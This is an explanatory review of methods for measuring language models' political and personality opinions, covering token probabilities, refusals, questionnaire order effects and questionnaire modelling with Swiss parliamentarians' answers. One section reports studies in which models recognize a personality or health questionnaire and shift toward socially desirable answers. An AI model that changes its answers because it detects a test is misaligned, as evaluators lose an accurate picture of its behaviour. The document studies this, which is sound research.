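Classifying written replies introduces its own errors. On the opinion questions, simple text matching identified the chosen option 55% of the time, while Mistral 7B did so 35% of the time without examples and 72% with four. Further training on 1,000 hand-labelled replies raised Mistral 7B's accuracy to 99%, and 80 labelled replies were enough for 96%. Readers therefore can't tell much about the quality of a model's classifications unless the researchers also checked a sample by hand.

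### How much the method changes the results

Ahnert and colleagues ran the largest comparison of recording methods, generating 32 million survey responses. They tested eight methods, all variants of the four above, on ten open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. That count includes two Qwen models twice, once with reasoning and once without. Each prompt described a real survey respondent and asked the model to predict that person's answer. Three of the four surveys asked about votes in the 2016 US election and the 2017 and 2025 German elections. The fourth was a Pew survey on social and cultural change.

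The experiment measures how well simulated respondents match real ones, not a model's own opinions, for which there is no correct answer to match. Ahnert and colleagues leave open whether their results apply to other uses of closed questions.

They first scored the predictions person by person, on a scale from 0 to 1 that gives every answer option equal weight. Restricting the output to one option scored 0.148 higher than using first-token probabilities on the US election, and 0.242 and 0.218 higher on the German elections. On the Pew questions, the difference was 0.015 and not statistically significant. Unusable outputs counted as wrong, and first-token methods produced more of them, particularly with reasoning models, so part of the gap comes from missing answers.

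For groups, such as women or people in one state, the aim is to match the whole distribution of answers. Kreutner and colleagues published regression coefficients from the same experiment that compare the other methods with restricted choice on total variation distance, the share of answers that would have to move to another option for the simulated group to match the real one. A coefficient of +0.147 means that about 15 more answers in every hundred would have to move than with restricted choice, and a negative coefficient means a closer match.

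| Survey | First-token probabilities | Stated distribution |
|---|---|---|
| US election, 2016 | −0.003 (not significant) | −0.074 |
| German election, 2017 | +0.147 | −0.057 |
| German election, 2025 | +0.194 | −0.013 (not significant) |
| Pew, 2021 | −0.049 | −0.168 |

Both teams, which share two members, advise against using token probabilities, but only some of the group results support this. First-token probabilities did badly on the German elections, where the prompts were in German and offered nine or ten options. They were no worse than restricted choice on the US election and slightly better on the Pew questions. Most studies of models' political opinions use questions more like Pew's, with a few ordered options.

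Stated distributions did at least as well as restricted choice on every survey. One likely reason is that a single choice doesn't record uncertainty. If a hundred people with the same description each have a 70% chance of voting for one candidate, a model that always names the most likely vote will predict a hundred votes for that candidate, while a model that writes "70%" each time will predict 70, the expected number.

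The recording method also affected stability. Ahnert and colleagues presented the options in full or as letters, in the original order or reversed. They measured agreement between the four versions on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. For models with 32 to 70 billion parameters, agreement was 0.27 with first-token probabilities, 0.60 with stated distributions, 0.74 with restricted choice and 0.76 with classified free answers. This result should carry over to opinion research more easily than the accuracy scores, because measuring agreement doesn't require a correct answer. Some of the instability in the previous section may therefore come from how researchers recorded the answers.

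### Nearly all-or-nothing probabilities

Even when token probabilities match the model's replies, they may show little more than which answer is most likely. Kang found this while studying question order. In polls of people, the share who give different answers to two questions tends to stay the same whichever question comes first, and Kang tested whether this also holds for a language model. The test needs a distribution of answers, which Kang took from the token probabilities of Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a small open model.

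At most about 0.00002% of the probability fell outside the two answer labels, so renormalizing couldn't have distorted the results. In spot checks, sampled replies agreed with the probabilities.

But the distributions usually put nearly all the probability on one answer. Kang called a pair of questions *saturated* if one answer had more than 99% of the probability in over half of the measurements. With direct questions, 17 of the 18 pairs were saturated. Asking the model to answer as a survey respondent in a given year changed many of the answers, but seven of the eight pairs tested that way were still saturated.

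When a model puts 99% on "yes", that figure is the probability it assigns to its next word, not the share of a population that agrees, as it would be in a poll. The figure can be very sensitive to how the options are labeled. When Kang swapped which option was A and which was B, some near-certain answers reversed.

Kang's pilot tested one small model, and Kang doesn't claim that instruction-tuned models are saturated in general. The result is consistent, though, with Santurkar and colleagues' finding that one OpenAI model typically put over 99% of the probability on a single option. Kang suggests several possible causes, including training that rewards committed answers, the A/B labels and genuinely strong preferences, but the experiment can't separate them. It is therefore worth checking how spread out the probabilities are before treating them like a distribution of survey answers.

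### Refusals

A model may also decline to take a side, and some recording methods miss this. Renormalizing the probabilities of "yes" and "no" discards the probability of a refusal. Restricting the output to a list of answers prevents refusals unless the list includes "prefer not to answer". Researchers who classify free replies can count refusals directly. Wang and colleagues found that the smallest Llama 2 model refused about half of the opinion questions, while the largest refused fewer than 10%.

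The treatment of refusals can change the result a lot. Suppose a model refuses 90 of 100 items and takes the left-wing side on eight of the remaining ten. It is left-wing on 80% of the items it answers and on 8% of all items. Forcing an answer to every item would give a third figure, which might be quite different from both. A single score can't show both how often a model refuses and which way its answers lean, so it makes sense to report the two separately.

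Wachter, Radloff and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLMs (Really) Ideological?*, built this separation into a statistical model. They used item response theory, which explains each response by a hidden trait of the respondent and by properties of the item. In their first stage, the trait is the tendency to avoid answering. The standard formula is

P(avoids item) = 1 / (1 + exp(−α(θ − β)))

where θ is the respondent's tendency to avoid, β is the level at which avoiding and answering are equally likely, and α is how sharply the item separates respondents. If θ is one unit above β, the probability of avoidance is 73% for an item with α = 1 and 95% for one with α = 3. A second stage then estimates left or right leaning from the remaining answers, without assuming that the steps from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree" are equally wide.

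Wachter and colleagues gave 105 statements about US politics to GPT-3.5 and a very small Llama model, and to versions of each they had trained to be liberal or conservative. Another model sorted each free-text reply into one of four levels of agreement or "prefer not to answer". The original GPT-3.5 avoided 92.6% of the statements and the original Llama 55.0%, compared with 0.4% to 12.6% for the partisan versions. When the original models did answer, they scored between their liberal and conservative versions.

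Wachter and colleagues conclude that ordinary models are less ideological than earlier studies claimed. The refusal rates are good evidence that forced choices hide a lot of avoidance, at least in these two older models. But they probably overstate outright refusal, because the five categories didn't include "neither agree nor disagree", so a reply that weighed both sides would most naturally be recorded as "prefer not to answer". The ideology score for GPT-3.5 is also based on the 7% or so of replies that took a side, which may not be typical of the rest.

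### Access to token probabilities

Anyone who runs an open-weight model can read the probability of every token, but the provider of a closed model decides whether users can see them. According to OpenAI's developer guide, *Using GPT-6*, developers can request token probabilities or set the temperature only when the model's reasoning effort is "none". GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol don't have that setting, so researchers can't get token probabilities from them. GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna do, but Terra reasons by default, so its probabilities describe a different configuration from the one most developers will use.

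Access to token probabilities can also be partial. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, users of several GPT-5 models reported that they could get the probability of the token the model had chosen, but that requests for the alternatives often caused a server error. The service Haller and colleagues used for the largest Llama 3.1 model returned only the probability of the token produced, so they sent the same prompt several times and forced a different answer each time. This gave them the probabilities of "yes" and "no" separately, but it works only if the provider lets researchers supply the answer themselves.

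Reasoning models pose a further difficulty, even when their weights are open. Ahnert and colleagues read the probabilities at the first token after the reasoning. By then the model may have written that it will answer "no", so the probability of "no" will be close to 1. That probability describes only one chain of reasoning, and another run might reach "yes".

The alternative is to ask the same question many times and count the replies. This works with any model that gives varied answers, but it costs more and is less precise. If a model answers "yes" half the time, the estimate of that share has a standard error of 10 percentage points with 25 independent replies and 5 points with 100.

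## Giving the model a whole questionnaire to answer

Those standard errors are valid only if replies are independent, and a model's replies within one questionnaire usually aren't, because earlier answers can influence later ones. Sixty answers from one questionnaire therefore give less information than sixty answers to direct questions.

A standard formula from survey sampling shows how much less. If the random errors in any two scored answers have a correlation of ρ, and a single answer has a variance of σ², the average of n answers has a variance of

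(σ² / n) × (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

With 60 items and a correlation of only 0.1, the second bracket is 6.9, so the average is about as precise as an average of nine independent answers. Once a questionnaire reaches a certain length, running it again in a fresh context helps more than adding items.

### How one answer affects the next

Earlier answers act as in-context examples. They set a format, so a model that has replied with a single letter twenty times will probably do so again. They can also set a stance. If a model has just answered in favor of a wealth tax and rent control, its context looks like a questionnaire filled in by a left-wing voter, and another left-wing answer is a natural continuation. A model can also detect a test more easily from several items than from one.

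In a battery, the model sees all the questions before it answers, so even the last question can affect the first answer. That can't happen in a sequential questionnaire. In both formats, an answer can affect only later answers. For this reason, *SCBO* (2026), which is about predicting people's survey answers in batches, treats the order of a batch as a separate problem.

Question order affects people's answers too. Kang recounts a 1997 Gallup poll that asked half its respondents about Bill Clinton and then Al Gore, and the other half about Gore first. When each man came first, 50% of respondents called Clinton honest and 68% called Gore honest. When each came second, 57% called Clinton honest and 60% called Gore honest, so the gap shrank from 18 points to 3.

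Kang shows that plain repetition can produce order effects. Suppose a respondent repeats the previous answer with probability r, and otherwise answers as if there had been no previous question. The chance of a "yes" to question B after question A is then

r × p(A) + (1 − r) × p(B)

where p(A) and p(B) are the chances of a "yes" when each question comes first. If these are 80% and 40%, and r is 0.25, the chance of a "yes" to B rises to 50%, even if the two questions have nothing to do with each other. The Gallup figures fit the formula with r at about 0.4 in both directions. Kang notes that polls in general don't follow it, so people must be doing more than repeating themselves.

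### Stability with and without earlier answers

Most experiments on shared context have used personality questionnaires. Political parties don't disagree over personality items such as daydreaming, and an effect on these items could be larger or smaller on questions about tax. The experiments are therefore more useful for showing what a shared context can do than for estimating how far it would move a political score.

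In *CAPE*, Sandhan, Cheng and colleagues (2025) gave seven models 120 personality items, first as direct questions and then in sequence, with all earlier questions and answers kept in the conversation. They changed one feature of the prompt at a time, using three variants of each, and measured the share of items that got the same answer under all three. The table shows this share for three of the models, first without and then with the conversation history.

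| What varied | GPT-4-Turbo | Llama 3.3 70B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (three identical runs) | 84.2% → 92.5% | 99.2% → 100% | 100% → 100% |
| Temperature | 70.8% → 90.0% | 88.3% → 94.2% | 40.0% → 24.2% |
| Wording of the options | 69.2% → 92.5% | 49.2% → 83.3% | 39.2% → 45.8% |
| Order of the options | 45.0% → 90.8% | 32.5% → 35.8% | 8.3% → 25.8% |
| Wording of the instruction | 52.5% → 32.5% | 13.3% → 76.7% | 39.2% → 16.7% |
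| Wording of the item | 54.2% → 85.0% | 46.7% → 73.3% | 55.0% → 50.8% |

Keeping earlier answers in the context made GPT-4-Turbo much less sensitive to the order of the options but more sensitive to the instruction. Sandhan and colleagues attribute the second effect to the model's heavy instruction tuning. Another possible reason is that the instructions weren't quite equivalent. One was to rate how accurately a statement described the model, and the other two were to rate how far the model agreed with it. This small difference could grow over the questionnaire because earlier answers influence later ones.

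Llama 3.3 70B became more consistent on every row, while the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B became less consistent on three. Size doesn't explain everything, though, because the consistency of the largest Llama model, with 405 billion parameters, fell from 61.7% to 36.7% when the wording of the options varied.

Tosato, Helbling and colleagues (2026) sound much more pessimistic in *Persistent Instability in LLM's Personality Measurements*. They gave models 71 personality items one after another, in 250 random orders and at temperature 0. Even in models with more than 400 billion parameters, the answers to a single item had a standard deviation of over 0.3 points on a five-point scale.

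They also compared answers to paraphrased items with and without conversation history. History made answers more variable in the group of 19 models below 50 billion parameters and less variable in the group of four larger models. This fits the *CAPE* results for paraphrased items, where history made answers more consistent for Llama 3.3 70B but not for Llama 3.1 8B. The two studies' results are therefore closer than their conclusions suggest.

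Tosato and colleagues report p < 0.001 for the group of four large models, but a rank test on four models can't give a value below 0.125, so the test must have counted individual items as observations. The result is good evidence about those four models, but it only weakly supports a claim about large models in general. Tosato and colleagues also point out that larger models give more extreme scores, which leaves less room for variation on a five-point scale.

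Part of the disagreement is over what counts as stable. In *Revisiting the Reliability of Psychological Scales on Large Language Models*, Huang, Jiao and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-3.5-Turbo a 44-item personality inventory under 2,500 combinations of instruction, item wording, language, option labels and option order, showing it 17 to 27 shuffled items at a time. The model's five trait scores had standard deviations of 0.3 to 0.4, compared with 0.7 to 0.9 among people, which the researchers judged satisfactory. But people's scores differ mainly because their personalities differ. A better comparison would be how much one person's score changes when they retake the test, which is presumably a lot less.

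Reasoning before answering doesn't seem to make answers more stable. Tosato and colleagues found that answers varied more across item orders when Qwen, DeepSeek and Claude models reasoned first, and in OpenAI's open models the variation grew with reasoning effort. In most of the Qwen and OpenAI cases, the models also became more confident in each answer, so confidence was a poor guide to stability. Sandhan and colleagues tested the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 separately, and its agreement fell from 64.2% without history to 14.2% with it. They suggest that the model sometimes looks for a pattern the user might expect, sometimes matches its earlier answers, and sometimes follows the majority of them. Many current systems reason by default, so results from older models without reasoning may make sequential questionnaires look more stable than they now are.

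### When consistency is only repetition

A stable result can still depend on the format. In *CAPE*, GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4-Turbo each had clearly different personality profiles with and without the conversation history. A researcher who used only one format could repeat the test and get similar scores without finding out that the other format gives different ones.

Sandhan and colleagues tested which format was more accurate by having the two GPT models play 32 fictional characters, including some from Harry Potter, and comparing the scores with human ratings of those characters. History reduced the average error from 6.9 to 6.5 for GPT-3.5-Turbo and from 6.7 to 6.4 for GPT-4-Turbo. Random answers gave an error of 8.2. The improvement is small, and a format that is more accurate for a well-known character may not be more accurate for a model answering as itself.

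Sandhan and colleagues also tested how much the models relied on their earlier answers by changing every earlier answer in the conversation to the middle option, "neither accurate nor inaccurate". The models normally chose that option for only two or three of the 120 items. After the change, the two GPT models chose it about 30 to 35 times, while Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.1 8B chose it every time.

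Sandhan and colleagues conclude that the GPT models partly draw on an intrinsic personality. A more cautious reading is that these models still responded to the content of the items, while the other two models just continued the pattern. A hundred identical answers in a row is an extreme case, but a model that starts a political questionnaire with several neutral answers out of caution could create a milder version of this pattern on its own.

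Item order had a similar effect. When Sandhan and colleagues shuffled the items, grouped them by trait or rotated through the traits, the GPT models' profiles barely changed, but those of Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.1 8B changed considerably, especially when the items were grouped. The same could happen in a political questionnaire that puts all its questions on migration together, since the model would answer the later ones with its first answer still recent in the context. Shuffling the items in every run would at least stop one particular order from determining the score.

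Pairs of opposite statements help to distinguish a consistent view from repetition, because a model that only repeats its previous answer will be consistent on similar statements but contradict itself on opposite ones. Sandhan and colleagues compared 38 pairs of items with similar meanings, such as "You take charge" and "You try to lead others", and 73 pairs that conflict, such as "You distrust people" and "You trust what people say". The models mostly gave matching answers to the similar pairs but often failed to give opposing answers to the conflicting ones.

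### Recognizing the test

A shared context can also shift answers by making the purpose of the questions obvious. In *Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses*, Salecha, Ireland and colleagues (2024) divided a 100-item personality questionnaire into batteries of different sizes and started a new context for each battery. As the number of items per battery rose from 1 to 20, GPT-4's answers became more socially desirable. On a five-point scale, its conscientiousness score rose from 3.25 to 4.20 and its neuroticism score fell from 2.87 to 2.02. The average change across the five traits was 1.2 times the standard deviation of human scores.

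All the models shifted in this direction. Increasing the number of items per battery from 1 to 10 produced a shift of 1.06 human standard deviations for GPT-4, 0.98 for Llama 3, 0.62 for Claude 3 Opus and only 0.18 for Llama 2. Larger and newer models generally shifted more. Rewording the items and changing their order made little difference, but reversing the meaning of every item roughly halved GPT-4's shift. A tendency to agree may therefore explain some of the shift, but not all of it.

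Salecha and colleagues attribute the shift to the models recognizing the test. Given five random items, GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3 identified a personality survey more than 90% of the time. The best evidence is that telling GPT-4 it was taking such a survey had about the same effect on a single item as showing it five items at once. A longer list can't explain that effect, because GPT-4 saw only one item.

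*Social Desirability Bias in Health Screening Questionnaire Responses Generated by OpenAI Models* (O'Malley, 2026) repeated the comparison with four health questionnaires. Four OpenAI models answered as a random member of the public, either one item at a time or with the whole questionnaire in one prompt. In 14 of the 16 combinations of model and questionnaire, the whole questionnaire produced healthier answers. GPT-4o mini's average depression score, for example, fell from 17.5 to 5.6 out of 27. But the same model's answers indicated more drinking when the prompt included all the alcohol questions, so the effect varies even within one company's models.

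"Bias" may be the wrong word for some of these changes. The average depression score in the general population is about 3, so a score of 17.5 is a very poor imitation of a random member of the public, and 5.6 is a much better one. The longer prompt may have made it clearer what kind of answers fit the questionnaire. O'Malley says that the design can't separate recognition of the test from other effects of presenting items together, such as a more clinical tone or a tendency to choose answers nearer the middle of the scale.

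One way to reduce socially desirable answers is to make respondents choose between equally flattering statements. *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs* (Okada, Furukawa and Bunji, 2026) had nine models play 50 invented people with known personalities, and told them either to answer honestly or to make the best possible impression. When the models rated 60 statements one by one, the two instructions led to very different scores. The difference was much smaller when the same statements were arranged in 30 equally desirable pairs and the models chose which statement in each pair fitted better. Their answers still largely reflected the intended personalities.

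Such pairs would be harder to build for political statements, because people disagree about which ones are desirable. The answer that makes a good impression also depends on the audience, as Törnberg and Schimmel's experiment with a conservative questioner suggests. None of these three studies measured political opinions, so it is unclear how a model's answers would change if it recognized a political test. It might favor the side it infers the questioner prefers, or become more neutral.

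### Matching human answers, and the cost

Kreutner and colleagues compared all three presentations on questions closer to politics. They gave ten models descriptions of 7,530 real participants in a US election survey, including age, race, income and ideology, and asked the models to answer as each person. On 16 items, the models rated from 0 to 100 how warmly the person felt toward groups such as Christians or liberals. Three runs per person produced about 10.8 million answers.

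The presentation barely affected how well the models predicted individuals. Llama 3.3 70B was off by about 18 points on average with all three presentations. The presentation had a modest effect on how well the answers matched the distribution within groups, such as conservative Hispanic women. The table gives the Wasserstein distance for six of the models. Here, that is the average number of points the answers would have to move for the two distributions to match.

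| Model | Direct question | Sequential | Battery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 14.73 | 14.18 | 13.56 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 15.17 | 14.00 | 14.26 |
| Phi-4-mini | 14.56 | 11.69 | 12.21 |
| Qwen3 4B | 15.18 | 13.75 | 15.59 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 16.39 | 16.48 | 17.62 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 27.52 | 18.66 | 18.15 |

For Llama 3.3 70B, a battery worked about 8% better than direct questions. Results varied among the small models. Direct questions worked best for Gemma 3 4B, and a battery worked worst for Qwen3 4B. Llama 3.2 1B improved the most with a shared context, but its answers still had a correlation of only about 0.2 with those of the people it was imitating. A better match for the group is therefore weak evidence that a model can reproduce individuals' answers.

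Llama 3.3 70B improved most on feelings toward gays and lesbians, where a shared context moved its answers toward the middle of the scale and closer to the real answers. In a study of the model's own opinions, the same change would make the model look more moderate, but researchers would have no correct distribution to check whether that was an improvement. In the experiment by Salecha and colleagues, GPT-4's personality scores moved the opposite way, from near the middle toward the ends, so there is no general correction for the effect of a shared context.

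Running time varied much more than accuracy. A full run with Llama 3.3 70B took about 1 hour 35 minutes as a battery, 3 hours 22 minutes with direct questions, and 9 hours 29 minutes sequentially. A battery needs one request per respondent instead of 16, while each request in a sequential questionnaire includes all the earlier exchanges. With 16 items, the model receives 120 earlier exchanges in total (0 + 1 + 2 + … + 15), and with 60 items, 1,770.

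Kreutner and colleagues recommend batteries as the default when the prompt contains a long description of a person, provided that researchers check the result against the other formats. Batteries use fewer tokens than direct questions, mostly because researchers send the description only once. The difference would be smaller in a study of a model's own opinions, where there may be no description.

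### Whether the answers hang together as people's do

People's opinions on different questions tend to be related. For example, people who want religion to have a bigger role in society are more likely to say that mothers of young children should stay at home. A model can match the average answer to each question and still get wrong how the answers are related.

Suppose half of a population agrees with each of two statements, and the answers have a correlation of 0.3. About 65% of people then give the same answer to both. A model that also agrees with each statement half the time, but with a correlation of 0.9, gives the same answer to both in 95% of its runs. Any score computed one question at a time would still show a perfect match between the model and the population.

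Libovický developed a measure for this, using the 143 World Values Survey questions mentioned earlier and treating each complete conversation with a model as one respondent. For every pair of questions, he calculated the correlation between the answers, once across people and once across conversations. This gives two tables of correlations, R(people) and R(model). The *self-correlation distance* is the size of the difference between them:

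d = ‖R(model) − R(people)‖

The double bars stand for the Frobenius norm, which is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The published values must be scaled in some way, since the diagonal alone would give an unscaled table of 143 questions a norm of about 12. They can therefore only be compared with one another. The distance between the populations of different countries ranges from 0.64 to 0.95.

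Libovický tested four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, asking either for just a number or for step-by-step reasoning first. These results are for English prompts and US respondents, with sampled answers. The average mismatch is the mean squared difference between the model's answers and the human averages, after converting every scale to run from 0 to 1.

| Model and prompt | Average mismatch | Self-correlation distance |
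|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, number only | 0.073 | 1.26 |
| Llama 3, reasoning first | 0.059 | 1.29 |
| Mistral, number only | 0.041 | 1.17 |
| Mistral, reasoning first | 0.022 | 1.62 |
| EuroLLM, number only | 0.059 | 1.56 |
| EuroLLM, reasoning first | 0.125 | 1.74 |
| Qwen 2.5, number only | 0.074 | 2.13 |
| Qwen 2.5, reasoning first | 0.062 | 1.25 |

Mistral's mismatch of 0.022 is small, equivalent to a typical error of about 1.3 points on a ten-point scale, and some Western countries differ from each other by as much. But its self-correlation distance of 1.62 is far larger than the distance between any two of the countries, including the United States and Iran. Its answers were too strongly correlated with each other, particularly on social and political attitudes. Across all the setups, those with closer averages tended to have a larger self-correlation distance, so the usual score can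 favor a model whose answers are unrealistically uniform.

Choosing tokens by greedy decoding raised the same Mistral setup's mismatch from 0.022 to 0.188, which is a typical error of about 3.9 points on a ten-point scale. Greedy decoding is also unsuitable for measuring correlations, which require answers that differ between runs. Libovický recommends sampling at least 100 conversations, while most of the earlier studies he reviewed used one to ten.

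It isn't obvious that one model's conversations should resemble a population. Libovický justifies the comparison by saying that a language model contains many speakers and each conversation samples one of them. If the aim is to find the model's own stated opinion, a better comparison might be one person answering the same survey many times, whose answers needn't show the correlations found across a society.

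The format itself may also explain some of the excess. With direct questions, the model gives each answer in a separate context, so any correlation between answers across runs would be due to chance. The correlations in Libovický's experiment therefore come from the shared conversation, where a model may be expressing a coherent outlook or just repeating itself. The measure doesn't distinguish between the two. A model continuing its own answers also has no outside information about which opinions go together in a real person. Questionnaire modelling supplies that information by putting a real person's answers in the context.

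## Questionnaire modelling: predicting a person's next answer

A person's first sixty answers can help a lot in predicting the sixty-first, because political opinions tend to be correlated. A politician who wants a national inheritance tax probably also wants the state to even out incomes. Barmettler found that two underlying dimensions accounted for 67% of the variation in how 184 members of the Swiss parliament answered 67 Smartvote questions. A model that can infer roughly where a politician stands on those dimensions has a good chance of predicting a missing answer.

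Haller and colleagues built questionnaire modelling on the same 67 questions. They wanted to compare base models with instruction-tuned ones, which is hard to do with direct questions. According to *Large Language Models are Perplexed by some Political Parties*, Labat and colleagues (2026) found that base models' answers to survey questions varied too much with the phrasing to be a usable measure of the models' bias.

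### From a politician's answers to a score

The respondents, 192 of the 200 people elected to the Swiss National Council in 2023, come from across the political spectrum. Barmettler's 184 members, all from the six major parties, include 58 from the right-wing SVP and 41 from the Social Democrats. *Aligning Large Language Models with Diverse Political Viewpoints* (2024) reports that 85% of candidates have a profile on Smartvote, which publishes the answers. Politicians who answer in public may stay closer to their party's line than ordinary voters do, which would make them easier to predict.

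The model's task is to predict each politician's response to seven value statements. In shortened form, they are:

- the innocent have nothing to fear from state security measures;
- everyone benefits from a free market in the long term;
- the state must redistribute income and wealth;
- it is best for a child if one parent stays at home;
- digitalization offers more opportunities than risks;
- punishing criminals matters more than reintegrating them;
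- stronger environmental protection is necessary even if it limits growth.

Haller and colleagues first reduced all the answers to yes or no. On the 60 policy questions, "rather yes" became "yes" and "rather no" became "no". Politicians had rated the value statements on a seven-point scale, so the three levels of agreement became "yes", the three levels of disagreement became "no", and neutral answers were dropped. That left 1,222 of a possible 1,344 answers to predict.

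The researchers built a separate prompt for each of these answers. The 60 policy questions appear in Smartvote's order, and the value statement comes at the end. Every question, including the value statement, comes with an instruction to answer "yes" or "no". The prompt leaves out the politician's answers to the other six value statements. Base models and instruction-tuned models get the same prompt.

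The researchers then read the probabilities of "yes" and "no" and averaged them over all the politicians. Averaging is essential because one politician's answers could push the model strongly to the left or right. With answers from the whole parliament, these pushes occur in the same proportions as the politicians' views.

### The formulas

For politician i, let qᵢ be the normalized probability of "yes", which is pᵢ(yes) / (pᵢ(yes) + pᵢ(no)) as before, and let aᵢ be the politician's real answer, with 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no". For n politicians, the *bias score* of an item is

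bias = (1/n) Σ qᵢ − (1/n) Σ aᵢ

It is positive if the model overestimates how many politicians agree, and negative if it underestimates this. The usual unit is percentage points.

*Personalization accuracy* uses only the more likely of the two answers. The predicted answer is "no" if pᵢ(no) is larger than pᵢ(yes), and "yes" otherwise. Accuracy is then

accuracy = (number of politicians predicted correctly) / n

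This figure should be compared with a baseline that ignores the context. About 89% of the politicians who took a side on the digitalization statement agreed with it, so a model that always predicts agreement would be right about 89% of the time. On the statement about criminals, it would be right only about half the time.

Suppose four respondents answered yes, yes, no and no, and three imaginary models gave them these probabilities of "yes":

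| | First person (yes) | Second person (yes) | Third person (no) | Fourth person (no) | Average | Bias score | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model X | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.55 | +5 | 4 of 4 |
| Model Y | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 | +45 | 2 of 4 |
| Model Z | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 of 4 |

Model X predicts everyone's answer correctly but still has a small positive bias, because it gives the correct answer a slightly higher probability for people who said yes (0.85 on average) than for those who said no (0.75). Model Y ignores the context. Model Z is wrong about everybody, but its errors cancel out, so its bias score is perfect. A bias score is therefore of little use without the accuracy.

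### An error in the variability formula

To test stability, Haller and colleagues reworded each value statement in K = 50 ways and calculated a bias score bₖ for each wording. They define *paraphrase variability* as

√( (1/K) Σ bₖ² )

and call it a standard deviation. A standard deviation measures distance from the mean, so the formula should be

√( (1/K) Σ (bₖ − b̄)² )

where b̄ is the average of the 50 bias scores. The difference matters for any model with a large bias. If Model Y had a bias of +45 under every paraphrase, its standard deviation would be 0, but the printed formula would give 45. In general, the square of the printed quantity equals the square of the standard deviation plus the square of the average bias. A strongly biased model could never get a low value, however stable it was.

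The mistake is almost certainly only in the printed formula. In the published results, GPT-3.5 has a bias of −46.2 points on the statement about criminals and a variability of 5.3, and the OLMo base model has a bias of −94.5 on digitalization and a variability of 0.0. The printed formula could hardly produce either pair, so the researchers must have subtracted the mean in their calculations.

### How much the wording still matters

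GPT-3.5 wrote the paraphrases, and some of them change the meaning slightly. One replaces "not guilty" with "not at fault", which is broader. Some of the measured variability may therefore come from reasonable responses to different claims. This affects all the procedures alike, so it shouldn't distort the comparison between them.

To save computing time, the researchers used only a tenth of the politicians for this test, about 17 per paraphrase. They seem to have used the same ones for every paraphrase, because the OLMo base model had a variability of exactly 0.0 on three of the statements. A different group each time would have changed the share of "yes" answers and made the variability greater than zero.

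The table shows the average variability over the seven statements, in percentage points, for the instruction-tuned models. In the middle column, the context contains the same 60 policy questions with random answers.

| Model | Direct question | Random answers in context | Real answers in context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 23.3 | 16.5 | 16.2 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 25.7 | 17.4 | 14.5 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 30.1 | 19.9 | 11.5 |
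| GPT-3.5 | 25.2 | 21.5 | 21.7 |
| OLMo 7B | 37.4 | 11.6 | 11.7 |

Questionnaire modelling was more stable than direct questions for every model. Variability fell by more than 60% for Llama 3.1 405B but by only about 14% for GPT-3.5. OLMo's figure looks good mainly because it answered "no" in 95% of cases.

Even so, a variation of 11 to 22 points is large, because typical bias scores are about that size. The standard errors that Haller and colleagues report for their bias scores, usually below 4 points, don't include this variation because they apply to one wording. For example, Llama 3.1 70B's bias score of 0.0 on state security, with a standard error of 3.7, isn't firm evidence that the model is unbiased. Its variability on that statement is 29.2 points, so many other wordings must have produced a large bias in one direction or the other.

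The comparison also favours questionnaire modelling for a reason unrelated to context, which is that it averages over about 17 prompts, while a direct question gives one probability per wording. A new wording that flips the answer to a direct question can move the score by up to 100 points, but one that flips the prediction for three of 17 politicians moves it by at most 18. Haller and colleagues didn't separate the effect of averaging from the effect of the examples.

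Researchers can average answers to direct questions too, over many wordings. The standard deviation across paraphrases is 23.3 points, so the average over 50 of them has a standard error of about 3.3 points. That is much more stable than questionnaire modelling with a single wording, and it takes 50 short prompts instead of 192 long ones. Stability alone is therefore a weak reason to prefer questionnaire modelling. Better reasons are that it works on base models and compares the model with real people. Researchers could also average its scores over paraphrases.

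### What random answers can do

The random answers were a control. They still show the model what kind of reply to give, but they don't describe a consistent person, since the same respondent may want both higher and lower taxes. If real answers stabilize the score by giving the model information about a person, random ones shouldn't stabilize it.

Random answers helped a great deal. For Llama 3.1 8B, they produced 6.8 of the 7.1 points of improvement, and the remaining difference is too small to be meaningful. For GPT-3.5 and OLMo, real answers were no better than random ones. Real answers clearly added something only in the larger Llama models, where they account for about a quarter of the improvement at 70B and nearly half at 405B.

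Most of the gain in the smaller models therefore comes from learning the answer format. After a direct question, Llama 3.1 8B spreads its probability over many tokens, which makes the normalized score sensitive to tiny shifts. Sixty examples concentrate the probability on "yes" and "no", which removes one source of instability. Haller and colleagues give a similar explanation, citing earlier research which found that models learn the set of possible answers from examples even when the answers in those examples are wrong.

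Random and real answers could still produce quite different bias scores. The sign changed for the Llama 3.1 70B base model on the environment and for Llama 3.1 405B on the free market, so two procedures can be about equally stable and still disagree about which way a model leans. Random answers also don't come from a real person whose next answer could be predicted, so comparing the result with the politicians' answers makes little sense. They are useful for showing where the stability comes from, but they can't replace the survey data.

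### Base models

Base models had the lowest variability. With real answers in the context, it was 4.6 points for Llama 3.1 8B, 4.3 for the 70B model and 1.9 for OLMo. These figures can't be compared with results from direct questions, because the base models usually gave little probability to either "yes" or "no" when asked directly. The detailed results list a variability of 0.0 for many of those cases, which reflects missing answers rather than stability.

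The low figures are also less impressive than they look, because a model whose probabilities nearly always stay close to the middle can't move far when the wording changes. Across all politicians and statements, the 70B base model gave "yes" an average probability of 55%, with a standard deviation of only 9 points, compared with 41 for the instruction-tuned version. OLMo's base model answered "no" to every statement in its original wording, and its answers moved noticeably only on stay-at-home parenting, where its variability was 9.5 points.

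### Statements where direct questions were steadier

The averages hide large differences between statements. Across the five instruction-tuned models and seven statements, direct questions were more stable than questionnaire modelling in 10 of 35 cases. The clearest example is the statement about punishing criminals, where this happened in four of the five models:

| Model | Direct question | Random answers | Real answers |
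|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.6 | 20.1 | 12.1 |
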